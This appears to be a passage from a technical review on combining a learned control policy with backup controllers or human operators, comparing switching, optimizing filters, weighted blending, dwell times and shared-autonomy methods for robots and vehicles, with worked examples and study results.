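The guardrails had two drawbacks in the tests. They began to intervene quite far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a limit. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by giving the backup controller more control near the limit, but they wanted the pilot to keep some authority there.

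### When the two sources pull in opposite directions

van Wijk and colleagues reproduced this kind of oscillation in a very simple simulation in 2025. An object moves along a line towards a wall and can accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared in either direction. The policy always pushes towards the wall at full strength, and the backup controller always pushes away at full strength. An optimizing filter brought the object to the wall and held it there. The state-dependent blend kept it safe too, but the object oscillated near the wall.

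The equations explain why. With weight w on the backup controller, the acceleration towards the wall is

(1−w)·1 + w·(−1) = 1 − 2w.

The two efforts cancel when w is one half. If β is 10 per metre, this happens 7 centimetres from the wall, where the object can stand still even though neither source alone would stop it there. The blend acts like a spring, pushing the object away from the wall when it is closer than this and back toward the wall when it is farther. The motion is only weakly damped, because near the wall the weight depends almost entirely on distance rather than speed. An object starting at rest 2 centimetres from the wall moves out to 13 centimetres, back to 3, and then out to 11.

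A filter avoids this by limiting how fast the object may approach, instead of mixing in the backup controller's full command. The policy can choose any command within that limit. Van Wijk and colleagues found the same difference in a simulation of an aircraft flying along the edge of a permitted airspace. The aircraft flew smoothly with the filter. With the blend, it never crossed the edge, but it rolled from side to side as the blend's weight swung between 0 and 1.

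The filter needs much more computation than the blend because it has to calculate how each possible action would change the whole simulated backup manoeuvre. For this aircraft, that means solving 72 differential equations at every step, while the blend simulates only the manoeuvre and solves 8. The team therefore proposed a compromise that keeps the average but calculates the smallest weight on the backup controller that satisfies the barrier condition. For the car at 45 metres, the condition requires braking at 3.75 and the backup controller brakes at 5, so the weight is 0.75. The compromise needs 24 equations for the aircraft, and it removed the oscillations in both simulations. With several controls, however, it can change the policy's action only in the direction of the backup controller's action, while a filter can choose any permitted action.

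In October 2026, Jäger and colleagues warned more generally that averaging two different controllers can create "unintended equilibria" or make conflicting efforts cancel each other. The object standing still 7 centimetres from the wall is an example of both. They also argued that proving such a system safe may force the designer to bring in the backup controller earlier than necessary. They made these points in a review of earlier research and did not test a blend themselves. The cancellation is easy to verify by calculation, but it is less clear how often it causes trouble in practice. Cancellation is also consistent with the F-16 proof, which rules out leaving the safe set but not oscillating or stopping inside it.

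### The case for smooth blending

The strongest argument for blending is that it helps the policy learn. In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trying actions and observing the results. When an override replaces an action completely, many different proposals from the policy lead to the same result, so the policy gets little information about how to avoid the next takeover.

Cao and colleagues designed AutoSafe, which they published in June 2026, to address this. It blends the policy's action with that of a backup controller throughout learning. The margin m runs from 1, deep inside the safe set, to 0 at the boundary, and the weight on the backup controller is

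w = (e^(p(1−m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1).

The learning process adjusts p between 1 and 25. Halfway to the boundary, the backup controller's weight w is 38% if p is 1 and less than 0.001% if p is 25. The policy explores by adding random variation to its actions, and the blend multiplies that variation by 1 − w, so exploration shrinks as the system nears the boundary. At the boundary, a separate rule gives the backup controller full control.

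The team trained AutoSafe and a version of Simplex with the same backup controllers on four simulated tasks, with five runs each. The table gives the average score and the average number of safety violations per run. Higher scores are better, including on the glucose task, where all scores are negative.

| Task | AutoSafe score | Simplex score | AutoSafe violations | Simplex violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
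| Balancing a pole on a cart | 478 | 385 | 0 | 0 |
| Controlling blood glucose | −131 | −124 | 0 | 0 |
| Flying a quadrotor to a target | 741 | 18 | 0 | 50 |
| Walking a four-legged robot | 2,015 | 1,881 | 0 | 0.2 |

The advantage is large and clear only for the quadrotor. Simplex did slightly better on the glucose task, and the difference for the walking robot is small compared with the variation between runs.

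The number of violations also depends on how early the backup controller gets full control. The quadrotor and walking results come from a setting halfway along the safety scale. When the backup controller got full control only at the outer boundary, AutoSafe averaged one violation per run on each of those two tasks. With an earlier takeover, at three quarters of the scale, neither method had any violations on any task. At that setting, AutoSafe still scored far higher on the quadrotor (694 against 23), but Simplex scored higher on the walking robot (1,970 against 1,479). The results support blending as a way to help some policies learn, but they are much weaker evidence that it is safer than a cautious switch.

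A separate experiment supports the explanation about learning. In a pole-balancing task, the backup controller returned the cart to the centre, while the policy had to reach a point 0, 10 or 20 centimetres away. For the 10 and 20 centimetre targets, Simplex stopped reducing its takeovers after about 20,000 steps, and the policy's estimates of how good its actions were became much less accurate. AutoSafe kept reducing the backup controller's weight. The controller and the policy had different goals, as in the wall example, but this policy was learning inside the blend and could adjust to it, while the policy in the wall example was fixed.

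Cao and colleagues also ran AutoSafe on a physical cart and pole, where a small Raspberry Pi computer chose actions 50 times a second. In three runs, the policy improved while operating safely and relied less and less on the backup controller.

Besides convex actuator limits, AutoSafe needs a backup controller with a certified safe region. The team derived both the controller and the region from a linear approximation of each system, so the certificate is only as reliable as that approximation. They also assumed that the safety margin changes roughly linearly between the policy's action and the backup controller's. They used this assumption to justify the shape of the weight, but safety at the boundary comes from giving the backup controller full control.

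AutoSafe also had far fewer violations than an optimizing filter, which averaged 877 per run with the quadrotor and 17,502 with the walking robot. This comparison is weak evidence about optimizing filters in general, because this filter's barrier functions measured only the distance to each limit and did not account for anything like a stopping distance, the same mistake as using d alone for the braking car. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter's optimization problem often had no solution near the boundary and that more tuning might have helped.

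Other research shows that learning doesn't always require a smooth blend. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) built an optimizing filter into the policy so that learning could account for the filter's corrections. They reported 100% safety in simulated lane-keeping and quadrotor tasks. Their method requires a known model of the system and a small region in which a certified controller stays safe. Outside that region, the backup controller is a learned policy. It needs no certificate because the filter simulates it and counts a state as safe only if the simulated recovery succeeds.

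*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) kept abrupt switching but changed the learning rule. The policy learns only from the choices it made while it had control, but it still accounts for the results of later recoveries. In three simulated walking and running tasks, the robots fell 21 to 255 times less often during training than with a standard method, and scored at least as well. The standard method had no recovery controller, so the drop in falls doesn't show how much the new rule contributed. On a simulated four-legged robot, 8.7% of the recovery controller's interventions ended in a fall.

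### Choosing between the designs

The guarantees in the table assume that the system starts in the safe set and behaves as its model predicts. The equation counts are for the simulated aircraft in van Wijk and colleagues' comparison.

| Design | What it needs | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching (Simplex) | A backup controller with a proven recovery region, and a prediction of where the next action leads | The backup controller takes over while it can still recover | Abrupt changes in commands, early takeovers if the proven region is small, and sometimes slower learning |
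| Optimizing filter | A barrier function that allows for actuator limits, and a model in which the action enters linearly | The system stays in the safe set, with the smallest permitted change to each action | An optimization at every step (72 equations), which may have no solution if the barrier function is wrong |
| Blend with a weight based on the margin | A backup controller, a way to calculate the margin, and a smooth weight that reaches 1 at the boundary | The system stays in the safe set if updates are fast enough | Little computation (8 equations), but early intervention and possible oscillation or standstill when the sources conflict |
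| Blend with the smallest sufficient weight | A backup controller, and a calculation of how both actions affect its recovery | The system stays in the safe set, with the least possible weight on the backup controller | Moderate computation (24 equations), and a choice limited to averages of the two actions |

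## How often control may change hands

A system that gives control to one source at a time never carries out an averaged command, but it can still mix two plans over time, as the corridor robot did when it alternated between plans A and B. A designer who rules out averaging therefore still has to decide how often control may change hands.

### One coin toss or many

A robot starts at sideways position 0, and a pit lies two steps ahead at the same position. Each step moves the robot forward and one position left or right. One policy always steps left and the other always steps right, so under either policy alone, the robot passes two positions to the side of the pit.

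Suppose the system tosses a fair coin to choose which policy has control. If it tosses once and keeps the chosen policy for both steps, the robot never falls into the pit. If it tosses again before the second step, the robot is equally likely to go left-left, left-right, right-left or right-right. Left-right and right-left both lead back to position 0, so the robot falls in half the time.

Making one policy's turns rare reduces the risk less than one might expect. If the right-stepping policy controls each step with probability w, the robot falls in with probability 2w(1−w), which is still 18% at w = 0.1.

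A longer approach can make harm much more likely, as it did for the corridor robot, which stayed safe only if four tosses in a row agreed. If a wider pit is ten steps away and only the two outermost positions are safe, two policies that never cause harm alone cause harm together in 99.8% of runs.

### Mixing under a limit on expected harm

The general version of this problem is the constrained Markov decision process. In each state, an agent picks an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state. The agent tries to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total harm below a limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019), for example, describes a task with a limit on the probability of hitting a rock.

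If the agent chooses policy A with probability w at the start, and otherwise B, and then keeps to its choice, its expected harm is the weighted average of the two policies' harms, as in the corridor lottery. The lottery therefore respects the limit whenever both policies do. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) notes that the same averaging holds for any expected quantity, and *Double Duality* (2024) cites work by Altman from 1999 for this kind of lottery. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) proves for a sensor problem that such a lottery can achieve the best long-run performance within a set of limits. It needs at most one more fixed policy than there are limits, so two policies are enough for a single limit.

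The expected harm may differ from this average when the agent chooses again at each step. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a small counterexample. If we read it as a safety problem, an agent in state 1 can either finish safely or go on to state 2, where it can either finish safely or fail.

| | Goes on to state 2 | Fails once there | Fails overall |
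|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10/11 | 1/11 | 8.3% |
| Policy B | 1/11 | 10/11 | 8.3% |
| One fair coin toss at the start | – | – | 8.3% |
| A new fair coin toss in each state | 1/2 | 1/2 | 25% |

Policy A often enters state 2 but handles it well, while policy B handles it badly but rarely enters it. Both policies keep risk within the 10% limit. The step-by-step mixture exceeds the limit because A often leads it into state 2, where B may then take over. The mixture is three times as risky as either policy, which makes this a clear example of the strong claim.

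*Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) proves a result that explains the difference. Choosing between policies at random at every step is equivalent to choosing one plan at random at the start, from a set that includes every step-by-step recombination of the policies' choices. In the pit example, that set has four plans, but testing the two policies separately covers only left-left and right-right. With ten steps, the set has 1,024 plans, and the tests still cover only two.

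Testing a few mixtures doesn't show that the others are safe either. *Actor-Critic based Improper Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that when a system mixes given controllers with fixed weights, its performance is not in general a concave function of those weights. Good results at two weights therefore don't guarantee good results in between. Some learning methods produce a lottery over policies, and averaging those policies into one before using them loses the guarantee. The reason is similar to one given in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024), that expected return is neither convex nor concave in the policy.

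There are two ways to choose step by step and still get the weighted average. One is to mix only policies that differ at a single step. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* presents an algorithm, StepMix, that does this. StepMix builds a sequence of policies between a trusted baseline and a new policy. Each one follows the baseline for some number of steps and the new policy after that, so neighbouring policies differ at only one step. StepMix evaluates each of these policies as a whole and mixes only two neighbours. In ten simulated trials it never fell below the required performance, though the task had only five states and three steps.

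The other way is to adjust the weight in each state to how likely each policy was to bring the agent there. If d(s) is the probability that a policy reaches state s, the weight on policy A should be

w·d_A(s) / (w·d_A(s) + (1−w)·d_B(s)).

This follows from Ding and colleagues' formula for recovering a policy from its expected visits to each state. In their example, an equal lottery gives A a weight of 10/11 in state 2, and the risk falls back to 8.3%. At the pit, only the left-stepping policy can bring the robot one position to the left, so that policy gets all the weight in that position. The system still chooses a policy at every step, but its second choice is always the same as its first.

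### Two stable controllers that fail by taking turns

Switching can also go wrong when there is no obstacle. The averaged-matrix counterexample earlier showed two stable controllers with an unstable average. Briat (2013), in *Convex lifted conditions for robust stability analysis and stabilization*, uses a standard pair that behaves differently:

stiff controller: [[0, 1], [−10, −1]]

soft controller: [[0, 1], [−0.1, −0.5]].

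The state consists of a position and a velocity. Both controllers act like damped springs that pull an object back to rest, but one spring is a hundred times stiffer than the other. Each controller is stable alone, and so is their average. If they take equal turns, starting with the stiff one, the long-run effect on a disturbance depends on the length of a turn:

| Length of each turn | Size of the disturbance after one round of two turns |
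|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | × 1.42 |
| 2 seconds | × 0.30 |
| 2.5 seconds | × 1.13 |
| 3 seconds | × 0.16 |

The 2.5-second case shows how the growth happens. The object starts 1 metre from the centre, and the stiff controller pulls it back. When that controller's turn ends, the object is only 6 centimetres from the centre but is moving at 0.92 metres per second. The soft controller is too weak to stop it quickly, so the object coasts to 1.13 metres on the other side. The stiff controller then pulls it back from farther out. After 100 seconds the object is about 11 metres from the centre.

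A minimum dwell time, the shortest period before control may change again, prevents this. Briat considers switches at half-second intervals and finds that the minimum for this pair is six intervals, or 3 seconds. Setting the minimum by trial is risky. In the table, turns of exactly 2 seconds work, but a minimum of 2 seconds does not, because it also permits turns of 2.5 seconds.

According to the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024), a sufficient dwell time always exists if all the controllers are linear and stable. Each controller has its own Lyapunov function, which falls while that controller is in charge. At a handover, the new controller's function may have a higher value than the old one's in the same state. The dwell time has to be long enough for the fall to outweigh this jump. If a handover can at most triple the value and each step reduces it by 20%, five steps are enough, because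 3 × 0.8⁵ is about 0.98.

A limit on the average rate of switching is weaker than a minimum time between switches. "At most twenty handovers a minute" averages one every 3 seconds but permits bursts. The usual definition of average dwell time, as *Stabilizing switching signals* (2017) describes it, allows a fixed number of fast switches before the limit takes effect. In *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, Della Rossa and Tanwani (2024) construct a case in which a dwell time guarantees stability if every interval between switches meets it, but not if the intervals meet it only on average.

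### Mixing at random and then verifying the result

A dwell time restricts handovers without looking at what the combined system does. Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016), in *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*, took the opposite approach. They let human and machine choices mix at random at every step, and designed the machine's part so that the mixture as a whole passes a formal check. Cubuktepe and colleagues refined the method in 2019. For a wheelchair that has to cross a room without hitting a moving vacuum cleaner, it works as follows:

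1. The designer models the room as a Markov decision process. An 8-by-8 grid with one moving obstacle gives 2,304 states.
2. People steer the wheelchair in a simulation, and a learning algorithm estimates how likely a person is to give each command in each state.
3. The designer sets a requirement, such as a probability of at least 0.7 of reaching the exit without a crash.
4. A program finds the mixed strategy that meets the requirement with the smallest change to the person's command probabilities.
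5. The program works backwards to the strategy the machine must follow, given the weight that the designer has assigned to the person in each state.

In step 4, the program picks a maximum permitted change and checks whether any strategy within that limit meets the requirement. It then raises or lowers the limit and repeats. Each check is a convex problem because its variables are the expected number of times the robot takes each action in each state, and the probability of success is linear in those numbers.

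One participant's own strategy would have succeeded with probability 0.546. The program raised this to the required 0.7 in 31 seconds, without changing any command probability by more than 0.03. A grid with 40,000 states took 28 minutes. In a second study, on planning drone flights, the required success probability was 0.9. Lowering the limit on expected flight time from 80 to 20 raised the largest change in command probability from 0.10 to 0.60, so in some states the machine largely replaced the operator.

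Jansen and colleagues argue that randomness avoids the strange results of averaging "up" with "down". The pit example shows that randomness alone isn't enough and that the check provides the protection. Suppose a hesitant operator steps left or right with equal probability each time, and the designer permits a fall in at most 10% of runs. The program can leave the first step alone. At the second, it must raise the probability of continuing in the same direction from 0.5 to 0.9, so the machine ends up supporting whichever side the operator has already started toward. Even if the machine always continues in that direction, the operator's weight at the second step can be no more than 0.2.

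The proof applies only if the operator behaves as modelled. Cubuktepe and colleagues calculate that 1,060 demonstrations would be needed to estimate the success probability to within 0.05 with 99% confidence. They also assume that the operator doesn't adapt to the assistance. The solution also depends on the particular operator. When they changed the drone operator's modelled command probabilities by up to 0.1, the solution changed by up to 0.27.

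### Commitment periods, return thresholds and replanning

Many systems have no model good enough for this kind of proof. Their designers can still restrict handovers with simpler rules, but each rule has drawbacks.

**A commitment period** keeps the current source in charge for a minimum time. A fixed period works well for controllers that return a system to rest, but poorly near obstacles. If a two-step commitment runs out when the robot has one step left before the pit, the next toss can send it back to position 0. Near an obstacle, the commitment should last until the robot has passed it.

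The main drawback is a slower response to new danger. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, and so needs 40 metres to stop, when a barrier appears 45 metres ahead just after the policy has begun a one-second commitment. The backup controller could have stopped the car 5 metres short of the barrier, but it gets control with only 25 metres left, and the car hits the barrier at about 12 metres per second. To be safe with this commitment period, the backup controller would have to withhold control from the policy whenever its next turn might end with less than 40 metres to go. At this speed, that means the car must have at least 60 metres when the turn starts.

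For controllers that return a system to rest, the wait can apply in one direction only. Let the soft controller be the policy and the stiff one the backup. Under a suitable measure, the soft controller can enlarge a disturbance by a factor of at most 4.3, however long it runs. Three seconds under the stiff controller reduce the disturbance to 22% of its size. Because 4.3 × 0.22 is less than 1, the disturbance shrinks over every round. The backup controller may therefore interrupt at any moment, as long as it then keeps control for at least 3 seconds. The drawback is that if the backup controller makes a mistake, nobody can correct it during those 3 seconds.

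**Different thresholds for taking and returning control**, which engineers call hysteresis, make handovers depend on the system's state instead of a clock. Suppose a policy drives a robot towards a wall at 0.5 metres per second, and a backup controller drives it away at the same speed. If both handovers happen at 1 metre from the wall, control may change hands at almost every check, which has nearly the same effect as averaging the two commands. If the backup controller takes over at 1 metre but returns control only at 2 metres, each controller's turn near the wall lasts at least 2 seconds.

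This rule lets the backup controller act the moment the robot reaches the threshold. With a dwell time, as *Robust output stabilization* (2009) points out, the system can drift far outside the range meant for the active controller before a switch is allowed. Separate thresholds restrict the policy, which can't work between 1 and 2 metres while the backup controller is backing the robot away. The gap between them also does little to prevent rapid switching if a jolt or a sensor error can carry the reading straight across it. *Uniting Control for Finite Time Stabilization of Nonlinear Detectable Systems* (2013) combines the two rules because the gap can't always prevent rapid switching. The added dwell time limits the number of switches in any finite period.

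**Replanning after each handover** means that the new source plans from the system's actual state and drops its earlier plan. A robot one position to the left of the pit, with one step to go, would then continue left whichever policy took over. The same rule would help with half-finished work in software. Replanning permits frequent handovers only if a safe option remains and the new source can use it. At 30 metres from the barrier, braking alone is not safe, but a controller that can also swerve has a safe plan.

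Replanning also takes time, during which the old command or a default has to run. The car can still swerve until it is 25 metres from the barrier, so a new source that takes over at 30 metres has a quarter of a second to plan the swerve.

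## Sharing control between a person and an AI

A person who shares control of a machine usually knows where it should go but cannot communicate the whole plan to the program. A joystick transmits only one direction at a time. The program has to infer the rest, and roboticists have argued for more than a decade about whether it should then average its own command with the person's.

### The case for policy blending

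Controlling a robot arm remotely is hard largely because an ordinary joystick sets only two numbers at a time, while placing a gripper takes six, three for its position and three for its rotation. Dragan and Srinivasa argue that the interface limits a robot that simply carries out such input. They want the robot to predict what the user is trying to do and help.

This help has two parts, prediction and arbitration. Prediction uses inverse reinforcement learning, a way of inferring someone's goal from their movements. Arbitration sets the weight on the robot's own command. Suppose a user steers a gripper towards two cups side by side. At first the robot can't predict which cup the user wants, so its command gets little weight. As the gripper veers left, the left cup becomes the more likely goal, so the robot plans a path to it and its command gets more weight.

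When the AI correctly predicts which cup the person wants, its command and the person's both aim at that cup. Averaging them then smooths out a clumsy approach without combining conflicting plans.

Dragan and Srinivasa first made their case in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, where they also showed that several earlier kinds of assistance were instances of policy blending. In their user study, the best weight varied even with the user, and they never argued for a fixed one. They also pointed out that prediction gets harder once the robot starts helping, because it predicts users' goals from how they steer, and its help changes how they steer.

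### Trautman's objection

By 2015, weighted averaging was standard for assistive wheelchairs, and researchers spent much of their effort on new rules of thumb for choosing the weight. Trautman asked when a weighted average is the right answer at all.

The argument replaces each side's single command with a bell curve over possible positions. Suppose the person's curve peaks at h with variance g, and the robot's peaks at r with variance s. A small variance means that the side has little room for compromise. The best joint choice is the position where the product of the two curves is highest, which is

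u = w·h + (1−w)·r, where w = s/(s + g).

This is a linear blend. The two variances determine the weights, and the less flexible side gets more weight. Linear blending is therefore optimal when each side has a single option.

Trautman then proved that linear blending is suboptimal in general when either side has several options. In that case the product of the curves has several peaks, but a linear blend uses only each side's top option. The result holds for any measure of agreement between person and robot.

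In the corridor example, suppose the robot gives 60% weight to passing the obstacle at +2 metres and 40% to passing at −2, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. The person steers for −2, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. An equal blend of the robot's preferred +2 and the person's −2 gives 0, which hits the obstacle. The formula above gives the person only 4% of the weight, so the robot passes at about +1.85 and overrides the person.

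Trautman's remedy is to choose jointly among all the options on both sides. The robot scores each of its options by multiplying the option's own weight by a factor that measures how well it fits the person's command:

score = weight × exp(−(distance from the person's command)² / (2(s + g))).

Passing on the left scores 0.4, while passing on the right scores about 0.0003 because it is 4 metres from what the person asked for. The robot therefore goes left, even though its own plan slightly favoured the right.

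Joint choice can also correct a person's mistake. If the person steers for −0.5, which would hit the obstacle, the left option still scores more than four times as high as the right one, and the robot passes the obstacle safely at about −1.94. An equal blend of −0.5 and the robot's top-ranked position would send it to 0.75, where it would crash.

Trautman also criticised systems that use a person's input to choose the robot's plan and then average that plan with the same input, which counts the input twice. Suppose the robot's plan is an equal mixture of the person's command and the robot's sensor data. Averaging that plan equally with the command raises the person's share from 50% to 75%, although the person has given no new information. A designer could correct the weight in a simple mixture like this, but Trautman saw no sound way to do so when the robot uses the input to guess the person's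 goal and plans from that guess.

The theorem shows that a linear blend can be suboptimal, which does not necessarily make it unsafe. A linear blend is still the best choice if the two favourites are close together, and joint choice is optimal only if the probabilities are right. The 2015 paper contained no experiments, and Trautman acknowledged that this left open whether the method was viable.

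*Breaking the Human-Robot Deadlock* (Trautman, 2017) extended the argument to a wide range of shared control methods, including ones that assign whole tasks to the person or the machine. If the robot chooses the left side of an obstacle and the person chooses the right, the robot can only freeze or collide under these methods. The paper also addressed the computation needed to consider every pairing. Three options for the person and five for the robot make 15 pairs, but most combine incompatible choices and have negligible weight. Trautman showed that the number of pairs worth keeping is the smaller of the two option counts, which is three in this case.

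### When a collision guard freezes the system

Adding a guard that rejects any unsafe command from the person may not be enough to make averaging safe. Trautman uses two driving examples to show why.

In the first case, a driver who has been reading looks up, wrongly believes the car is about to crash, and jerks the wheel towards oncoming traffic. An equal blend of the driver's steering and the car's would carry out part of the swerve. A collision guard would override the driver's steering, and the car would continue safely.

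In the second case, the same car has to merge into heavy traffic. The program finds no route that meets its safety threshold, so its best plan is to wait. The driver makes eye contact with another motorist and sees a gap, but the guard rejects the driver's command and the car stays where it is. Removing the guard would again expose the car to the startled driver's commands.

Under joint choice, the program still includes the merge as an unlikely option, and the driver's command makes it the leading one. The startled driver's command can't do the same for a swerve into oncoming traffic, because that isn't among the program's options.

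These are thought experiments, and they depend heavily on the program's list of options. An option may have a low probability because it is dangerous, perhaps because a cyclist is in the gap, and the driver's command would then promote a bad plan. A guard could also be less strict than the one in the example. It could block only commands that take the car out of the safe set, which would permit a merge that the program would not have chosen but could still abandon.

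*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) tested another way to avoid committing to a single guess about the user's goal. The robot keeps a probability for every possible goal and picks the action with the lowest expected cost across all of them. Because this method averages costs instead of commands, an action that hits an obstacle scores badly whichever goal the user has in mind, as long as the cost includes collisions.

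In a user study, people worked faster and gave less input with this method than with a standard system that predicted a goal and then blended, but their ratings were mixed because some disliked giving up control. The comparison supports reasoning about several goals at once, but its main findings are about speed and effort, not safety.

### Equal blending, takeover and agreement-based weighting

A more recent test used robots that learn from large collections of demonstrations. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, worked with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The model acted alone until a person touched the controls. The team then compared three ways of combining the two commands:

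- **Equal blending** gave each command half the weight.
- **Takeover** gave the person full control of the arm's movement.
- **Agreement-based weighting** set the policy's weight to 1/(1 + e^(−6c)), where c is the cosine of the angle between the two commands.

With agreement-based weighting, the policy gets 99.8% of the weight when the commands point the same way, 50% when they are at right angles and 0.2% when they point in opposite directions. All three methods used separate rules for the gripper, because half-opening it is not a workable compromise between holding a cup and letting it go.

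Fourteen people tried two tasks in simulation, and 13 of them tried two more on a physical arm. They attempted each task three times with each method. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| | Simulation | Physical arm |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Teleoperation (person alone) | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% |
| Agreement-based weighting | 75.0% | 67.2% |

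Equal blending was the weakest of the three combined methods in both settings. Still, in simulation it matched the person alone and far outperformed the policy alone, and on the physical arm it did much better than either. Because it never did worse than both, the results don't support the strong claim.

The figures also don't refute the idea that blending two safe plans can produce an unsafe one. They measure task success, and a failure could be a harmless timeout or, on the physical arm, a knocked-over object. Neither source was reliable alone, so the study didn't test the blending of two safe plans. The ranking of the three methods is uncertain. The team compared each one with teleoperation, and in simulation only agreement-based weighting had a significantly higher success rate.

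Equal blending probably did poorly in simulation because one task required the person to keep pushing against the policy. If the policy pushes at 60% of full speed and the person pushes back at 100%, the arm moves at 20%. Participants rated the workload of equal blending at 53 out of 100 in simulation, slightly above the 49 for teleoperation, while the other two methods scored just over 30. On the physical arm, all three methods reduced the workload.

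Agreement-based weighting solves the problem of opposed commands but not the corridor problem. Suppose the policy steers 45 degrees to the right of straight ahead and the person steers 45 degrees to the left. The commands are at right angles, so each gets half the weight and the robot drives straight into the obstacle. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that both equal blending and agreement-based weighting can cause collisions when the person and the policy choose different sides. Under agreement-based weighting, users can avoid the collision by steering directly against the policy, which gives them almost full control, but they have to notice the problem in time.

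The user's skill also affected how much the method mattered. On ten simulated tasks, an expert user succeeded in 93% to 97% of attempts with the three combined methods, compared with 99% by teleoperation and 15% for the policy alone. The combined methods took 11 to 13 seconds on average, and teleoperation took 46. In another expert test, on a physical arm, equal blending closed a drawer in 80% of attempts, compared with 100% for both teleoperation and agreement-based weighting and 25% for the policy alone. Equal blending did worse than teleoperation, the better of its two components, which fits the weak claim.

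People did not always prefer to share control, even when they succeeded more often with it. One participant, a man with quadriplegia who was very experienced with robots, ranked teleoperation first. He finished tasks on the physical arm about 15% faster with the combined methods and succeeded just as often, but he found them more work.

### Blended corrections as training data

A blend can also produce data for improving the policy. In a common training method, a person watches the robot work, takes over when it makes a mistake, and adds the correction to the training data. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the takeovers with blends. The robot carried out a mixture of the person's command and the policy's, and the policy learned from that mixture.

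The system gave the policy less weight when the two commands disagreed, when the situation was unlike the training data, or when the person pushed harder on the controls. It calculated separate weights for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, because people rarely control all of these at once. The policy's weight averaged one half across the experts' corrections.

Two of the researchers gave corrections over five rounds of training. The table shows how often the resulting policies then succeeded without any help.

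| Task | Trained on blended corrections | Trained on takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Scooping almonds into a bag (physical robot) | 50% | 15% |
| Putting a can in a cupboard (physical robot) | 70% | 40% |
| Preparing coffee (simulation) | 27% | 19% |
| Thawing food in a microwave (simulation) | 12% | 5% |
| Moving an object to a cabinet (simulation) | about 90% | about 90% |

The gains on the physical robot are large, but each figure comes from only 20 attempts. With blended corrections, the robot succeeded 10 times with the almonds and 14 times with the can, compared with 3 and 8 for the other method. Blending also did better in every training round on both tasks. On the cabinet task, both methods levelled off at the same success rate, but blending reached 85% with a third fewer correction episodes.

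Smith and colleagues suggest that the advantage arose because movements changed 57% less abruptly when a correction began or ended, and because the corrected paths stayed 14% closer to the existing training data. A policy probably learns more easily from a correction that resembles what it already does.

Fourteen people with little robotics experience gave corrections on the two physical tasks, seven on each. Policies trained on their blended corrections did better than those trained on their takeovers in three of four comparisons, but the gains were smaller than with expert corrections. With the almonds, training on the novices' takeovers reduced the policy's success rate to zero. Blending shortened the novices' sessions, but the team found no reliable difference in workload, and participants did not perceive the blended control as smoother.

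The most important result for someone who needs to override a robot comes from a side experiment. On the coffee task, the team measured how long the robot took to follow the person's command closely once a correction began. The median was 0.15 seconds with takeover, 0.20 with the adjustable blend and 1.15 with a fixed equal blend. A gripper moving at 20 centimetres per second travels 4 centimetres in 0.20 seconds and 23 centimetres in 1.15. A method that is much too slow for stopping a policy can still be good for teaching it. The fixed blend produced better training data than takeover, with success rates of 15% and 5% respectively after three rounds.

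### Using the person's command to guide the policy

Trautman's joint choice needs a list of the robot's options. A modern learned policy doesn't provide one, but it can generate many different actions for the same scene. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to avoid averaging finished commands.

Their policy starts with random numbers and refines them step by step into an action chunk, a short run of future movements. Assistron treats the person's joystick command as an imprecise measurement of the movement the person wants. It then looks for actions that are likely under

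p(action | command) ∝ p(command | action) · p(action).

The last term is the policy's own distribution of actions, and the term before it is higher for actions close to the person's command. At every refinement step, the system nudges the unfinished action towards the command. How strongly the person steers the result depends on a setting for how imprecise the system assumes the command to be.

Linear blending applies the person's command to go left only after the policy has produced a movement that passes to the right, and then averages the two. Conditioning applies the command earlier, while the policy could still produce a movement to the left.

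Song and colleagues compared conditioning, linear blending and direct joystick control on one task, putting a grape in a drawer. Each participant completed the task twice with each method. The robot's path was significantly shorter with conditioning than with either of the other methods. Conditioning was also significantly faster than direct control, but the team reported no significant difference in time between conditioning and linear blending.

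They explain the shorter paths much as Trautman would have, saying that linear blending works poorly when the policy has several options and picks one that conflicts with the user's choice. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured time and path length rather than collisions.

People were no more successful with the full system, Assistron, than with a joystick alone. Seventeen novices had seven minutes to complete five household tasks, such as opening a drawer and putting a pen in a cup. They completed 91.3% of the tasks with Assistron and 96.3% with the joystick, while the policy completed 13.7% when given only their spoken instructions. Assistron required active input only 56.5% of the time, and participants reported less mental and physical effort with it, but they trusted it less than the joystick.

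Conditioning assumes that the policy could have produced roughly the action the person wants. Song and colleagues warn that the person and the policy may conflict when it couldn't have, and they suggest detecting these cases and returning to pure teleoperation. This is a serious weakness in an override, because people often intervene when the policy would not produce the right action. The calculation is also approximate, and it doesn't check the resulting movement for collisions.

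### Blending goals instead of commands

Another approach lets the person influence where the machine is going and leaves all the steering to a planner. Jiang, Warnell and Stone (2021), in *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle*, built such a system for a simulated wheelchair. It repeats four steps:

1. The system turns the user's joystick movements into a goal two metres from the wheelchair.
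2. It calculates a direction that points mostly away from nearby obstacles and partly along the recent movement of the user's goal.
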